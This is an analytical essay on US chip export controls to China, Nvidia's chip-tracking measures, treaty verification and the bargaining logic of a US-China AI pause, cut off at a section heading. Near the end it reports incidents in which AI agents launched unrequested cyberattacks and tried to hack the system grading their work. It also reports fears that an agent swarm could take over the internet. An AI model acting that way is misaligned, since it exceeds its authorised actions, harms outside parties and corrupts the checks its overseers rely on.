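The AI Overwatch Act entered the Senate's version of the defence bill, the NDAA, in July (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). China objected to the plan to add all three measures (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed their own versions of the NDAA (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026).

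The last approval came on 3 December from Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico as saying Scott had not signalled support before. The next day, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that leaders expected to release the combined text within days. None of the bills is law yet, and provisions can be removed late in the process. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House backing, lobbied to have a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, removed from the defence package.

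Negotiators have already weakened one provision, so that ASML and similar companies would need American permission to service restricted machines in China instead of facing a complete ban. The AI Overwatch Act now addresses Chinese companies' remote use of chips in foreign data centres, so part of the Remote Access Security Act's purpose may become law anyway. A clear statute would make the new BIS rule on renting chips harder to challenge, since the rule reverses the bureau's earlier position.

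### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act would let the Commerce Department choose how chips are tracked. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) explains that the draft allows facility inspections or statements from companies as well as timing replies from chips. A statement is much easier to fake than a reply time. CSET recommends letting companies choose their own method at first, so that they can test the options before BIS settles on one.

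The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 gives the department a year after enactment to impose the first checks, up from 180 days in the original bill of May 2025. If the defence bill becomes law this month, the deadline will be December 2027. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) calculates that stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory until about four years after enactment, because the department would have two years to assess them and two more to require them. The longer deadline for the first checks has some technical justification. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar counts a method as near-term if governments could have it working in about a year. But if powerful AI arrives as early as Amodei thinks possible, the checks will start too late.

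Rehman also objects that the bill mentions "periodic" audits rather than surprise ones, which gives a dishonest owner time to move chips before the auditors arrive. A better clause would make companies tell BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has stayed out of forbidden countries, so they would have to explain why a chip had stopped responding.

The checks would apply when someone exports a chip or transfers it abroad, so they would do little about chips that smugglers have already brought into China. Nvidia could offer the software for older chips, but smugglers would have no reason to install it.

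### Nvidia's measures of 30 November

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately said the company could meet the requirements. Nvidia has not confirmed this, and Foster has nothing in writing.

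On 30 November, three days before Jensen Huang testified to the Senate, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. The software lets them verify the identity and location of their chips for government audits. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), it uses server data and communication delays to judge whether a chip is where it should be. This makes it hard to argue that tracking chips after sale is infeasible.

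Nvidia also promised to keep checking customers' sites after delivery, to apply the new remote access rules worldwide, and to support writing those rules into law. It is creating a chief compliance officer position and has appointed a vice president to lead a new national security team. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) quotes a server seller with customers in Malaysia who calls the new government rules "another hurdle" for honest buyers but would gladly adopt the software if it helped them get chips approved.

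Fleet Intelligence covers a little over 100,000 chips, less than 2% of the number Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026. The new requirement will increase coverage, but it applies only to neoclouds, and prosecutors in the Supermicro case accused people at a server maker. A company policy is also easier to reverse than a law, and Nvidia adopted this one under intense political pressure.

### What each side gains

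For people who want a lead, tracking would improve enforcement, and the formula from the previous section gives an idea of how much that would help. If smuggled chips are a third of China's computing power, as Epoch AI's median estimate implies, removing them would leave China with two thirds as much and make the American advantage one and a half times as large. With computing power growing fourfold a year, that adds three and a half months to the lead, or about six weeks if Chinese laboratories also share in sixfold yearly gains from better algorithms. Real checks would add less, because they would miss some smuggling and leave earlier chips in place. Still, a few weeks or months matter when the whole lead may be only three to six months.

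For people who want a halt, the more valuable part is a register. Rehman, who supports a pause, points to an optional clause that would let the Commerce Department record the location and user of every advanced chip that leaves the country. Rehman wants the clause to be compulsory because the records could help inspectors verify a treaty later. This is one blogger's reading of the bill, but it is consistent with the MIRI draft, which requires such a register. IAPS also recommends combining location checks with a central register, in its case to enforce export controls.

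Suppose the register lists 1,000 H100s at the data centre in Johor and an inspector finds 900. An official who wants to preserve the American lead would need to know whether the other 100 went to China, but wouldn't be concerned if they turned up in Texas. A treaty inspector would have to trace them in either case, because 100 H100s are more than six times the cluster size at which the MIRI draft requires registration. Both would need the register to notice that the chips were missing.

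### What a treaty would still need

Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the three bills in the defence package, said that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged", but most of the chips that matter for a halt never leave the country. The Chip Security Act would not cover Colossus 2, which is in Tennessee, or Huawei's campus at Horinger, which runs on Chinese chips. A treaty that bound the United States and China would have to cover both sites.

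Inspectors would also need to know what the chips are doing. A chip in its approved building could be used to answer customers' questions or to train a model that a treaty forbids, and its reply to a landmark would take the same time either way. The MIRI draft relies on cameras, power readings and inspectors to detect forbidden uses. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that an AI system could examine code and commands on site and report only whether a project had kept to its declared limits, without revealing secrets. They call the idea speculative, and both governments would have to trust the inspecting system.

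Reply times also can't be used to tell whether chips are in the same cluster. Two chips within 300 km of a landmark could be in the same rack or in different cities, and enforcing a treaty limit on clusters requires knowing which. A register of the chips' addresses would help, provided inspectors could visit the sites.

Control of the system would also have to change. Under the American plans, an American company would make the chips and BIS would supervise the checks, so China would have little reason to believe the results about American data centres. It also would not want Washington to hold the only list of Chinese data centres. The two countries would need landmarks, keys and records that both could test.

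Foster's next proposal comes closer to what a halt requires. He plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require advanced chips to have a licence to operate, similar to the chip licences in the Pause Button report. A system would verify the licence before a chip could connect. This would deal with chips that smugglers stop from reporting their location, because a chip without a valid licence would be of little use. Licensing could also let one government switch off computers in other countries, so foreign buyers would have more reason to object to it than to location checks.

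### Tracking chips to keep them from terrorists

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) gives a different reason for tracking chips. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former Google CEO, and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI. They want governments to track advanced chips mainly to keep them from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. They compare chips to uranium. Rival great powers all have an interest in keeping bomb material from terrorists, and Hendrycks and his colleagues think the same holds for chips that could help someone design a biological weapon or attack a power grid. They propose monitoring shipments, keeping inventories, adding location features to chips and verifying that owners have taken old chips out of service.

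"Superintelligence Strategy" rejects both a race for dominance and a voluntary moratorium. The paper argues that if the United States built a secret superintelligence project in the desert, China would see it by satellite and sabotage it, since China could not accept either American dominance or the risk that Americans would lose control of the AI. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It also argues that a moratorium would fail because armed forces want the capabilities it would forbid and nobody could verify that rivals had stopped.

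Like people who want a lead, Hendrycks and colleagues want the United States to stay competitive, and they urge it to make advanced chips at home in case it loses access to Taiwan. But they also think superpowers will not tolerate falling far behind, which suggests that a two-year lead might provoke an attack before anyone could use it to improve safety. Like people who want a halt, they expect that fully automated AI research at full speed would probably end in a loss of control. Their objection to a moratorium is weaker against the MIRI draft, which includes inspections and the threat of force. They themselves say that the threat of attack would give countries leverage to demand inspections.

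The comparison with uranium is weakest for small groups. Terrorists would not need to train a model if they could download a good one and run it on a few chips, and the best downloadable models are now only months behind the best closed ones. A register would not be a reliable way to find a single server. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore also want developers to guard the weights of their most capable models, but that would not cover weights that companies choose to publish.

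Tracking chips works better against a pariah state that wants thousands of them, but it then depends on China's cooperation. Washington can require Nvidia to report where its chips go, but only Beijing can require the same of Huawei. China therefore has to be a partner in the system, yet the bills now before Congress treat it as the main country to keep chips out of.

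## Whether the controls make a deal with China more likely

Some supporters of the chip controls think pressure from the controls would persuade China to sign a treaty. Critics think this pressure destroys the trust that any treaty would depend on. People who want an international pause have argued both positions, so different goals don't explain the disagreement.

### The case for keeping the controls until a treaty replaces them

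The leverage claim is that chip controls make China more willing to agree to a treaty halting the race to powerful AI. Chinese leaders would have little reason to stop if they expected to win or draw level, but if they expected to lose, a halt that bound both countries would look better than carrying on. Chip controls make losing more likely. On this view, the United States should trade away its chip advantage as part of a treaty, because lifting the controls beforehand would give up its leverage.

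Supporters add that the controls have already harmed relations with China, and that lifting them now would give China the chips without making Beijing forget the past four years. They also deny that the controls treat China as an outlaw, since governments routinely refuse to sell rivals fighter jets, satellite parts and other goods with military uses.

The argument that the diplomatic damage has already been done supports keeping old controls more than adding new ones. The US has kept adding controls, and China's objections to the bills now before Congress suggest that new measures do further harm to relations.

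### Why critics think trust is scarcer than leverage

Leverage helps bring about a pause only if the government that holds it wants one. Critics point out that the Biden administration had no plan for a pause when it imposed the controls, and that the Trump administration has shown even less interest. They also think that the United States has plenty of leverage without the controls, because of its wealth, alliances and armed forces, but that China doesn't trust it to keep a bargain and the controls reduce that trust further.

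Critics also argue that lifting the controls would still improve relations with China, though relations would remain worse than if the United States had never imposed them. They compare the controls with President Trump's tariffs of April 2025. Markets fell when he announced the tariffs and partly recovered when he partly withdrew them, even though investors had just seen how abruptly he could change course.

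The market example is weaker than it looks, because share prices recover when companies expect to pay lower tariffs, whether or not anyone trusts the president more. Critics have a better example in the longer history of the two countries, whose soldiers fought each other in Korea in the early 1950s. In 2000 the United States granted China permanent normal trade relations. Trust did recover, but it took decades, and people who fear that superintelligence will arrive soon don't expect to have that long.

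Chinese distrust also has causes that predate the chip controls. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* describes a conversation in Beijing in which the American columnist mentioned that Washington and Moscow took more than a decade after the Cuban missile crisis to build nuclear coordination. "That did not end well for the Soviet Union," the Chinese counterpart replied. Someone who associates arms control with the Soviet collapse would be wary of a treaty with the United States even if Nvidia could sell freely in China.

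### How much trust China would need

Leverage and trust both matter, and some simple algebra shows how they trade off. The letters have new meanings here. Let *p* be the probability, in the eyes of Chinese leaders, that the United States would keep its side of a deal. Let *D* be the value to China of a deal that the United States keeps, *B* the value of a deal that the United States breaks while China obeys it, and *R* the value of carrying on racing. China accepts if

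*pD* + (1 − *p*)*B* > *R*.

The left side is the average of a kept deal and a broken one, weighted by how likely each is. As long as a kept deal is better for China than a broken one, China accepts only if

*p* > (*R* − *B*) / (*D* − *B*).

Suppose *D* is 6, *B* is −4 and *R* is 3. These numbers, like all the values below, are invented. China then needs *p* to be above 0.7. If chip controls make racing less promising and cut *R* to 1, China only needs *p* to be above 0.5.

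The controls have lowered the level of trust China needs to accept a deal by 0.2, so they help only if they reduce its actual trust by less than that. For example, if China's trust would be 0.65 without controls, that is too low for a deal. If the controls reduce it to 0.55, China now accepts. If they reduce it to 0.45, China still refuses, and relations are worse. If China's trust would instead be 0.75 without controls, it would accept a deal without them, and controls that reduced its trust to 0.45 would prevent that deal.

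The controls might change more than *R*, and a government can also influence *B* and *D* by other means.

| Situation (invented values) | *D* | *B* | *R* | Trust China needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 6 | −4 | 3 | 0.70 |
| Controls make racing less promising | 6 | −4 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Controls also make a broken deal more dangerous for China | 6 | −6 | 1 | 0.58 |
| Controls are in force, and the deal would lift them | 8 | −4 | 1 | 0.42 |
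| No controls, but inspectors would catch American cheating early | 6 | 0 | 3 | 0.50 |

Controls make a broken deal more dangerous for China because it would start further behind when it discovered the cheating. That cancels part of the gain from leverage. Promising to lift the controls makes a deal more likely, but only if the United States is willing to lift them. People who support the controls in order to stay ahead of China are usually unwilling to do so.

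In this example, inspections lower the trust China needs as much as the controls do. If China could discover American cheating within weeks and resume its own work, a broken deal would do it little harm, and the trust it needs would fall from 0.7 to 0.5 without any pressure. Inspections should also increase *p* itself, because a government that expects to be caught has less reason to cheat. Wagman (2026) similarly argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that a workable pact needs shared warning signs and enforceable brakes rather than trust.

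*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a scenario in which such inspections are lopsided. An American company develops AI that can do almost all remote work, while the United States holds about 80% of the world's AI chips. China threatens war if development continues. To avoid war, the two governments agree that China may check that American development is moving slowly. Most of the monitoring takes place in the United States because China has so few chips. China might also get access to older American models or a share of the economic gains.

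In this scenario, China's shortage of chips makes it afraid of falling behind and therefore more willing to threaten war, and the United States makes the larger concession. The leverage claim depends on a country negotiating when it is losing a race, but it might instead use force to stop the winner.

### Whether the United States would accept equal terms

Critics argue that the controls make the United States less likely to sign a treaty. China's government teaches that technological backwardness exposed the country to a century of humiliation by foreign powers, from the First Opium War to 1949, and China has caught up in many other technologies since 1990. It is therefore unlikely to accept a permanent place behind the United States, and would probably insist on the same limit on AI abilities for both countries. While the United States is ahead, an equal limit would require American developers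 to pause until China catches up or to give up abilities they already have. An American president would have to sacrifice more if the lead were larger.

The same condition applies to the United States, with its own values and its own trust in China. The invented values are again 6 for a kept deal and −4 for a broken one. If racing is worth 3 to the United States, it will sign only if its trust in China is above 0.7. If the controls raise the value of racing to 5, its trust must be above 0.9. At 6 or more, no amount of trust is enough. A deal requires both countries to sign, and a policy that makes China more willing can make the United States less willing.

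Critics suggest that this may be why the United States and the Soviet Union didn't agree to limit their nuclear arsenals until 1972, when the Soviets had more or less caught up. But in 1963, when the American arsenal was still far larger, the two countries and Britain agreed to ban most nuclear tests. Unequal powers can apparently agree on some restraints, though the test ban didn't require the United States to give up any weapons.

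A government that is ahead in AI can still have selfish reasons to hold back. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) argues that the United States would benefit from showing rivals that it will not use powerful AI to dominate them, because this would make a preventive war less likely. The paper notes that the United States at times shaped its nuclear forces during the Cold War for stability rather than for winning a war.

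Fear of losing control of AI could have a similar effect. If leaders in both countries came to believe that an AI race would end with nobody in control, racing would be worth little to either of them, whoever was ahead. Evidence of danger therefore lowers *R* for both countries, and sharing it openly might even build trust, whereas the controls lower *R* only for China. This is a reason to think that convincing evidence of misalignment would do more for a treaty than another round of restrictions, although such evidence is much harder to produce on demand.

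### Threats, offers and the price of a chip

In October 2026, the law professor Peter Salib and his co-author Simon Goldstein proposed combining pressure on China with the promise of equal treatment. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will never agree to slow down if the deal leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States should be prepared to use the threat of "throttling", or holding China back, to encourage a mutual deal. They had also argued against an AI race in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025), which called international collaboration the rational American response to China's advances.

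The bargaining condition suggests why pressure and equal terms work better together. Suppose an unequal deal is worth only 2 to China. Without pressure, racing is worth 3, so China refuses however much it trusts the United States. With pressure, racing is worth 1, and China might sign, but only if its trust is above 0.83. Under the same pressure, an equal deal worth 6 requires trust of just over 0.5.

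A threat is useful in bargaining only if the government can choose not to carry it out. Much American pressure consists of standing rules, and some of it may soon become law. If the AI Overwatch Act passed, a president who wanted to offer China Blackwell-class chips in a deal would probably have to go back to Congress while the Act's ban on them lasted. Advocates who want leverage should therefore prefer a law that states the conditions for lifting the ban, though those who want to preserve a lead would see that clause as a weakness.

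The idea of trading chips for concessions was proposed for other countries before China. *The AI Export Dilemma* (Winter-Levy, 2024), written for the Carnegie Endowment, describes a "strategy of leverage" in which Washington would sell chips to countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates in exchange for specific commitments. It falls between a strategy of control, which would keep advanced AI among close allies, and a strategy of diffusion, which would sell it widely.

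Some proponents would ask only for commitments about AI. A buyer might have to report AI incidents, protect model weights against theft, check who rents its data centres and keep a register of its chips. Others would ask for foreign policy concessions too, such as distance from Huawei, votes at the United Nations or support for a peace agreement. The wider list suits a president who likes deals, but every unrelated request uses up leverage that could have secured a safety commitment.

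Some evidence suggests the strategy can work on a small country. G42, the leading technology company in the United Arab Emirates, reportedly sold its holdings in Chinese firms and removed its Huawei equipment before Microsoft got the licences it needed for their partnership. But Winter-Levy lists several difficulties. Washington has to judge correctly how badly the other country wants the chips, or it may give away a strategic technology for too little in return or ask for so much that the buyer turns to China. Negotiations also take time, and separate limits for each country become a public ranking of how much the United States trusts them.

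China is much harder to persuade. It makes its own chips, though too few, and as the other great power, it has none to defect to. It has also held back imports of the H200, so permission to buy more would be a weak incentive. Access to better chipmaking equipment would probably be worth more to Beijing, but neither group of supporters wants to offer it. Advocates of a lead want to withhold that equipment, and MIRI's draft treaty restricts it too.

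In *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), the London think tank Chatham House doubts that chips give the United States much power over AI development. It cites smuggling and more efficient algorithms. It adds that the benefits of AI depend on how widely people use it, and that smaller models trained on older chips may be good enough for many purposes. It therefore wants limits on training compute, control over access to finished models, and checks on cloud customers, applied together with allies.

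These objections show that the leverage is limited, but it can still help. If smuggling and better algorithms mean the controls reduce the value of racing only from 3 to 2.5, the trust China needs falls from 0.7 to 0.65. The controls would then be worthwhile only if they lowered China's actual trust by less than 0.05, which is a hard condition to meet.

Chatham House also criticizes American policy as inconsistent, which matters more for bargaining. The White House has loosened some controls while Congress tries to tighten them. The think tank is mainly worried about allies, who cannot plan around such a policy, but China has the same problem. Beijing has little reason to make concessions in exchange for the removal of a restriction that may disappear anyway, or for a promise that the next Congress may undo.

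### China can apply pressure too

China also has a chokepoint in rare earths, metals that manufacturers use in magnets and electronics. Bresnick (2026) writes in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* that Beijing's restrictions on rare earth exports "spooked" the Trump administration into seeking a truce over technology. Just Security's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026) describes how the two countries escalated their trade and technology restrictions during 2025 and then negotiated to roll them back. By the end of that year, the administration was holding back from answering Chinese cyberespionage with new export controls because it feared upsetting the truce.

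The US and China used their leverage against each other in 2025 and reached a truce over trade and technology, which is a bad sign for people who hope to exchange the controls for a pause in AI development. Tariffs and rare earth supplies affect companies and voters now, while the benefits of a pause are uncertain and mostly in the future. A president who can trade the controls for either economic relief or a pause is likely to choose the relief because it comes sooner. When President Trump gave up part of the chip advantage by approving H200 sales to China, his terms did not limit Chinese AI development.

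Rhodium Group thinks the United States will most likely commit neither to strict enforcement nor to a trade, because it fears Chinese retaliation and because the influence of technology executives in the White House keeps changing. This might be the worst policy for reaching a treaty. China would still have reasons to resent the United States and pursue self-reliance, but it would not feel enough pressure to negotiate or have a clear offer to accept.

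### How Beijing received Amodei's appeal

The response to Dario Amodei's essay of 12 September 2026 gives some evidence of how China reacts when a proposal combines AI safety with containment. The essay called for both slower development of frontier AI and tighter controls on chips for China. According to *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), China's foreign ministry dismissed the calls for slower development as "fearmongering".

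Chinese state media focused on the restrictions. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes Xiang Ligang, a Chinese commentator on technology policy, who called Amodei's argument contradictory. Xiang said Amodei accepts that pacing AI worldwide would require China's cooperation, yet wants to slow China down and widen the American lead. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, thought Amodei was also protecting Anthropic from Chinese open-source models.

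In a separate editorial, the newspaper called the essay a "Cold War playbook" and accused Amodei of trying to preserve an American monopoly. But The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026) quotes the editorial's warning that excluding China would raise the "risks of loss of control" in AI development. So the newspaper accepted that people could lose control of AI, and used that danger to argue against the restrictions.

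Some reports made the official response look harsher than it was. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, quotes the commerce ministry as calling Amodei's essay further proof that the United States wants technological hegemony. But according to Global Times, the ministry issued a statement a few days before the essay, in reply to American accusations of distillation. The remark probably comes from that statement and so was not about Amodei's proposal.

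These reactions fit the critics' view that containment makes China suspicious of safety proposals. But Beijing also has commercial reasons to reject a slowdown, so it might have rejected a version without the chip controls too. Singer thinks China rejected the proposal because of geopolitics, and may change its position if Chinese companies find evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models.

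American leaders were no more receptive. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said on 8 September that the United States couldn't pause because the Chinese wouldn't. On 14 September President Trump dismissed the essay's appeal, saying he wanted to keep the American lead because "whoever wins AI wins". Each government could now cite the other's attitude as a reason not to pause.

### What Beijing asked for before the September talks

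China's state broadcaster, CCTV, published two principles for AI talks shortly before Amodei's essay appeared. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) reports that many observers read them as China's conditions: the two sides should distinguish genuine security threats from technological competition, and the United States should prove that any rules also bind its own companies, for example through outside audits.

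Neither principle, as the think tank reports it, requires Washington to lift the chip controls before talks begin. That is evidence against the stronger claim that the controls make talks impossible. But the demand to separate security from competition is relevant to the controls, because a Chinese negotiator could classify them as competition.

The Center for American Progress argues that the two governments need a common interest more than mutual trust. It thinks the Communist Party probably fears a rogue model from an American laboratory more than one from a Chinese laboratory, which the Party believes it can control. If so, a deal that slowed American companies would be worth a lot to Beijing, and *D* would be high even before anyone offered chips. President Xi Jinping has said publicly that AI must remain under human control, although such statements commit him to very little.

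The think tank suggests starting with a hotline for urgent AI incidents, an agreed definition of a genuine security threat and a working group on pacing. It also wants both countries to publish their research on alignment and control, since better safety methods in one country reduce the danger to the other. Any of these could build some trust while the controls stayed in place.

### Whether to call export controls AI safety

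Zilan Qian, of the Oxford China Policy Lab, argues that people should not call export controls "AI safety", because this makes it harder to promote AI safety in China and elsewhere. According to *Export Controls Are AI Safety*, a published reply, Qian describes American researchers who shared their work on export controls with Chinese nationals or assumed Chinese nationals would support it. Qian quotes the saying "your butt decides your head", meaning that people's opinions depend on their position.

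The reply's author accepts much of this, including that researchers have been naive to expect Chinese colleagues to help restrict China, and that the controls create winners and losers. But the author maintains that a policy favouring one country can still lower existential risk, and that the controls do so by reducing the number of actors who can build powerful AI.

The author also argues that different institutions can pursue containment and engagement at the same time. The US government and the think tank RAND can work on controls while METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Concordia, which works on AI safety in China, talk to Chinese developers. The author prefers this combination to containment alone, and containment alone to engagement alone. The author compares the combination to nuclear policy, in which governments try to stop the spread of weapons and also cooperate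 on the safety of power stations.

Whether export controls count as AI safety is partly a matter of definition. Qian's practical point, about a loss of trust that researchers could avoid without changing the policy, is harder to dismiss. If American safety researchers present a policy against China as a universal good, their Chinese colleagues have reason to wonder whether other safety proposals also serve American interests. The first CCTV principle expresses the same suspicion. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* gives a historical reason for that suspicion. It traces the controls partly to the idea of restricting compute to govern AI, and says China gradually became the main target.

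Having some institutions call for international cooperation and others for tighter controls helps only if Chinese officials treat those institutions as separate. Officials may see a small research group as separate, but they are less likely to make that distinction when the same company calls for both, as Anthropic has done.

The reply also suggests a compromise, in which the United States would stop selling chips to China but let Chinese companies rent computing power in the cloud, with checks for dangerous uses. This proposal was based partly on the view that the frontier models of the time seemed well below a dangerous level. That view is out of date, since OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in July 2026 that internal models had hacked outside organisations. The November rule on remote access has also moved American policy in the opposite direction. Still, renting has an advantage for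 people who want a halt, because the chips' owner can monitor how customers use them and cut off access if a treaty requires it.

### Agreements reached while the controls were in force

The controls have not stopped the United States and China from agreeing on some AI rules. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026) discusses a November 2024 agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi that a human must control any decision to use a nuclear weapon. The chip controls were then two years old. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to create a channel for discussing AI safety.

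The next meeting was a stricter test, because Washington issued its rule on rented computing power just before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November. The two leaders still agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety and made progress on tariffs, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that they also agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

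Critics can answer that Beijing has not finished reacting. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) shows that the dispute over chips remained open when the leaders left, and analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the new restrictions to test the improvement in relations. Critics can also point out that three friendly summits took place in the year after Washington loosened its H200 policy, as they would expect if easing the controls builds trust. But tariffs, oil and rare earths changed in the same period, so nobody can tell how much the chips mattered.

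The agreements also required little of either country. None of the reported terms limits how capable a model either country may train or lets inspectors into a data centre. A government can accept a hotline with very little trust because it would lose almost nothing if the other side broke its promise, but stopping work on frontier AI while the other side secretly continued could be disastrous. Success with hotlines is therefore weak evidence about whether the controls leave enough trust for a halt.

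EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen Trump opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety. A country that is behind can more easily favour coordination, and Xi did not offer to stop Chinese development. But the episode fits the objection that a lead makes the United States less willing to accept equal terms. Neither the Biden nor the Trump administration has publicly offered to lift the chip controls in exchange for a verified pause, so Beijing has never had to choose between such a deal and continuing to race.

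## Spending the lead on a slowdown

In 2026 some supporters of chip controls began to combine the two arguments. They want the controls to widen the American lead, and they want American companies to use that lead to develop AI more slowly. The best-known advocate is Amodei, who in January still called a substantial slowdown untenable.

### From keeping options open to slowing down

In an interview with Axios early in the year, Amodei compared selling AI chips to China to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". He said cutting off the supply chain would give the United States "the time and the buffer" to deal with AI's dangers. In February he also discussed a slowdown that both countries would carry out and verify.

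Amodei's June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, gives the controls a broader purpose. He writes that many safety advocates, including Anthropic, had so far pushed for measures that "preserve optionality", make it easier to react quickly later or show what is coming. His examples are transparency laws, chip export controls and data on how AI affects jobs. Export controls keep options open because a government can allow chip sales later but cannot take back chips that have already been sold.

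Amodei thought these measures were no longer enough. He asked for compulsory outside testing of powerful models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. But he did not yet ask companies to develop AI more slowly, and in his section on geopolitics he argued for staying ahead. He suggested that a country three years behind in AI could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. He credited the controls with much of the American lead and wanted democracies to share chips among themselves while denying them to adversaries.

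Others were moving towards a slowdown. Anthropic's June report *When AI Builds Itself*, about AI systems that could design their own successors, said the world should have the option to slow or pause. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a statement on pacing.

### What Amodei proposed in September

On 12 September Amodei went further, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the improvement of their models. In *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, Puel (2026) calls this a change of direction from January.

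Amodei had changed his mind for two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. And in an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. The agents had also tried to hack the system that graded their work. They did little damage, but Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm that was no better aligned could use a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, to take over the entire internet.

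He proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access its employees have. The evaluators check how the company trains its models as well as the finished models, report incidents, and confirm that the company is keeping its promises. Anthropic committed itself to this step immediately.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and needs government support, probably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.
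3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as possible, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Amodei says that pacing means companies take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outsiders confirm they have done so. It does not mean halting training or technical progress. He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about deception or loss of control, as today's models can. He believes that if a slowdown gave developers "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels, they could greatly reduce the risk.

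In the essay, Amodei calls for chip controls as strict as any he had sought before. According to Stan, he wanted Washington to ban sales of powerful chips and chipmaking machines to China, and to act against smugglers and against Chinese companies that use foreign data centres remotely. Global Times adds that he wanted action against distillation and expected these measures, if governments and companies carried them out well, to "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years".

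*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) describes Amodei's rule that democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slow down by more, those projects could pull ahead. Chip controls are supposed to lengthen the lead and so allow a longer slowdown.

### How long a lead lasts

Suppose Chinese developers keep moving at their usual speed and American developers slow to a fraction *f* of that speed. The lead then shrinks by 1 − *f* months every month, so a lead of *L* months lasts

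*L* / (1 − *f*) months.

A 12-month lead lasts 24 months if American developers work at half speed, and 12 months if they stop completely.

| American lead | Lasts at a full stop | Lasts at half speed | Lasts at three-quarter speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months (Raschka's estimate for December 2026) | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| 7 months (average since 2023) | 7 months | 14 months | 28 months |
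| 12 months (low end of Anthropic's hope for 2028) | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months |
| 24 months (high end of Anthropic's hope for 2028) | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months |

The seven-month average comes from Just Security.

A gentler slowdown lasts longer but does not gain more time. In 24 months at half speed, American developers make 12 months of progress, so they end up 12 months behind where they would have been, as if they had stopped for a year. If they start with a 12-month lead and China does not slow down, Chinese developers reach any given level 12 months after Americans would have reached it at full speed, whatever Americans do in the meantime. American restraint therefore cannot delay that level by more than the length of the lead. A current lead of three to seven months is well short of Amodei's extra year or two.

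The choice of speed still matters because it determines which models researchers can study during the extra time. They would spend all of it on today's models if developers stopped, but could spread it over several generations if developers only slowed down. Slowing down therefore fits Amodei's view that researchers learn more about alignment from more capable models.

But a gentle slowdown can leave part of the lead unused if the danger is close. Suppose American developers have a 12-month lead, and a swarm that could take over the internet is six months of normal progress away, the short end of Amodei's estimate. At half speed, they would get there in 12 months with six months of their lead left. To use the whole lead first, they would have to slow to a third of normal speed.

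These figures are also based on letting the lead fall to zero, which Amodei does not want. If the United States insisted on staying three months ahead, it could spend none of a three-month lead and only four months of a seven-month lead.

### What chip controls would have to achieve

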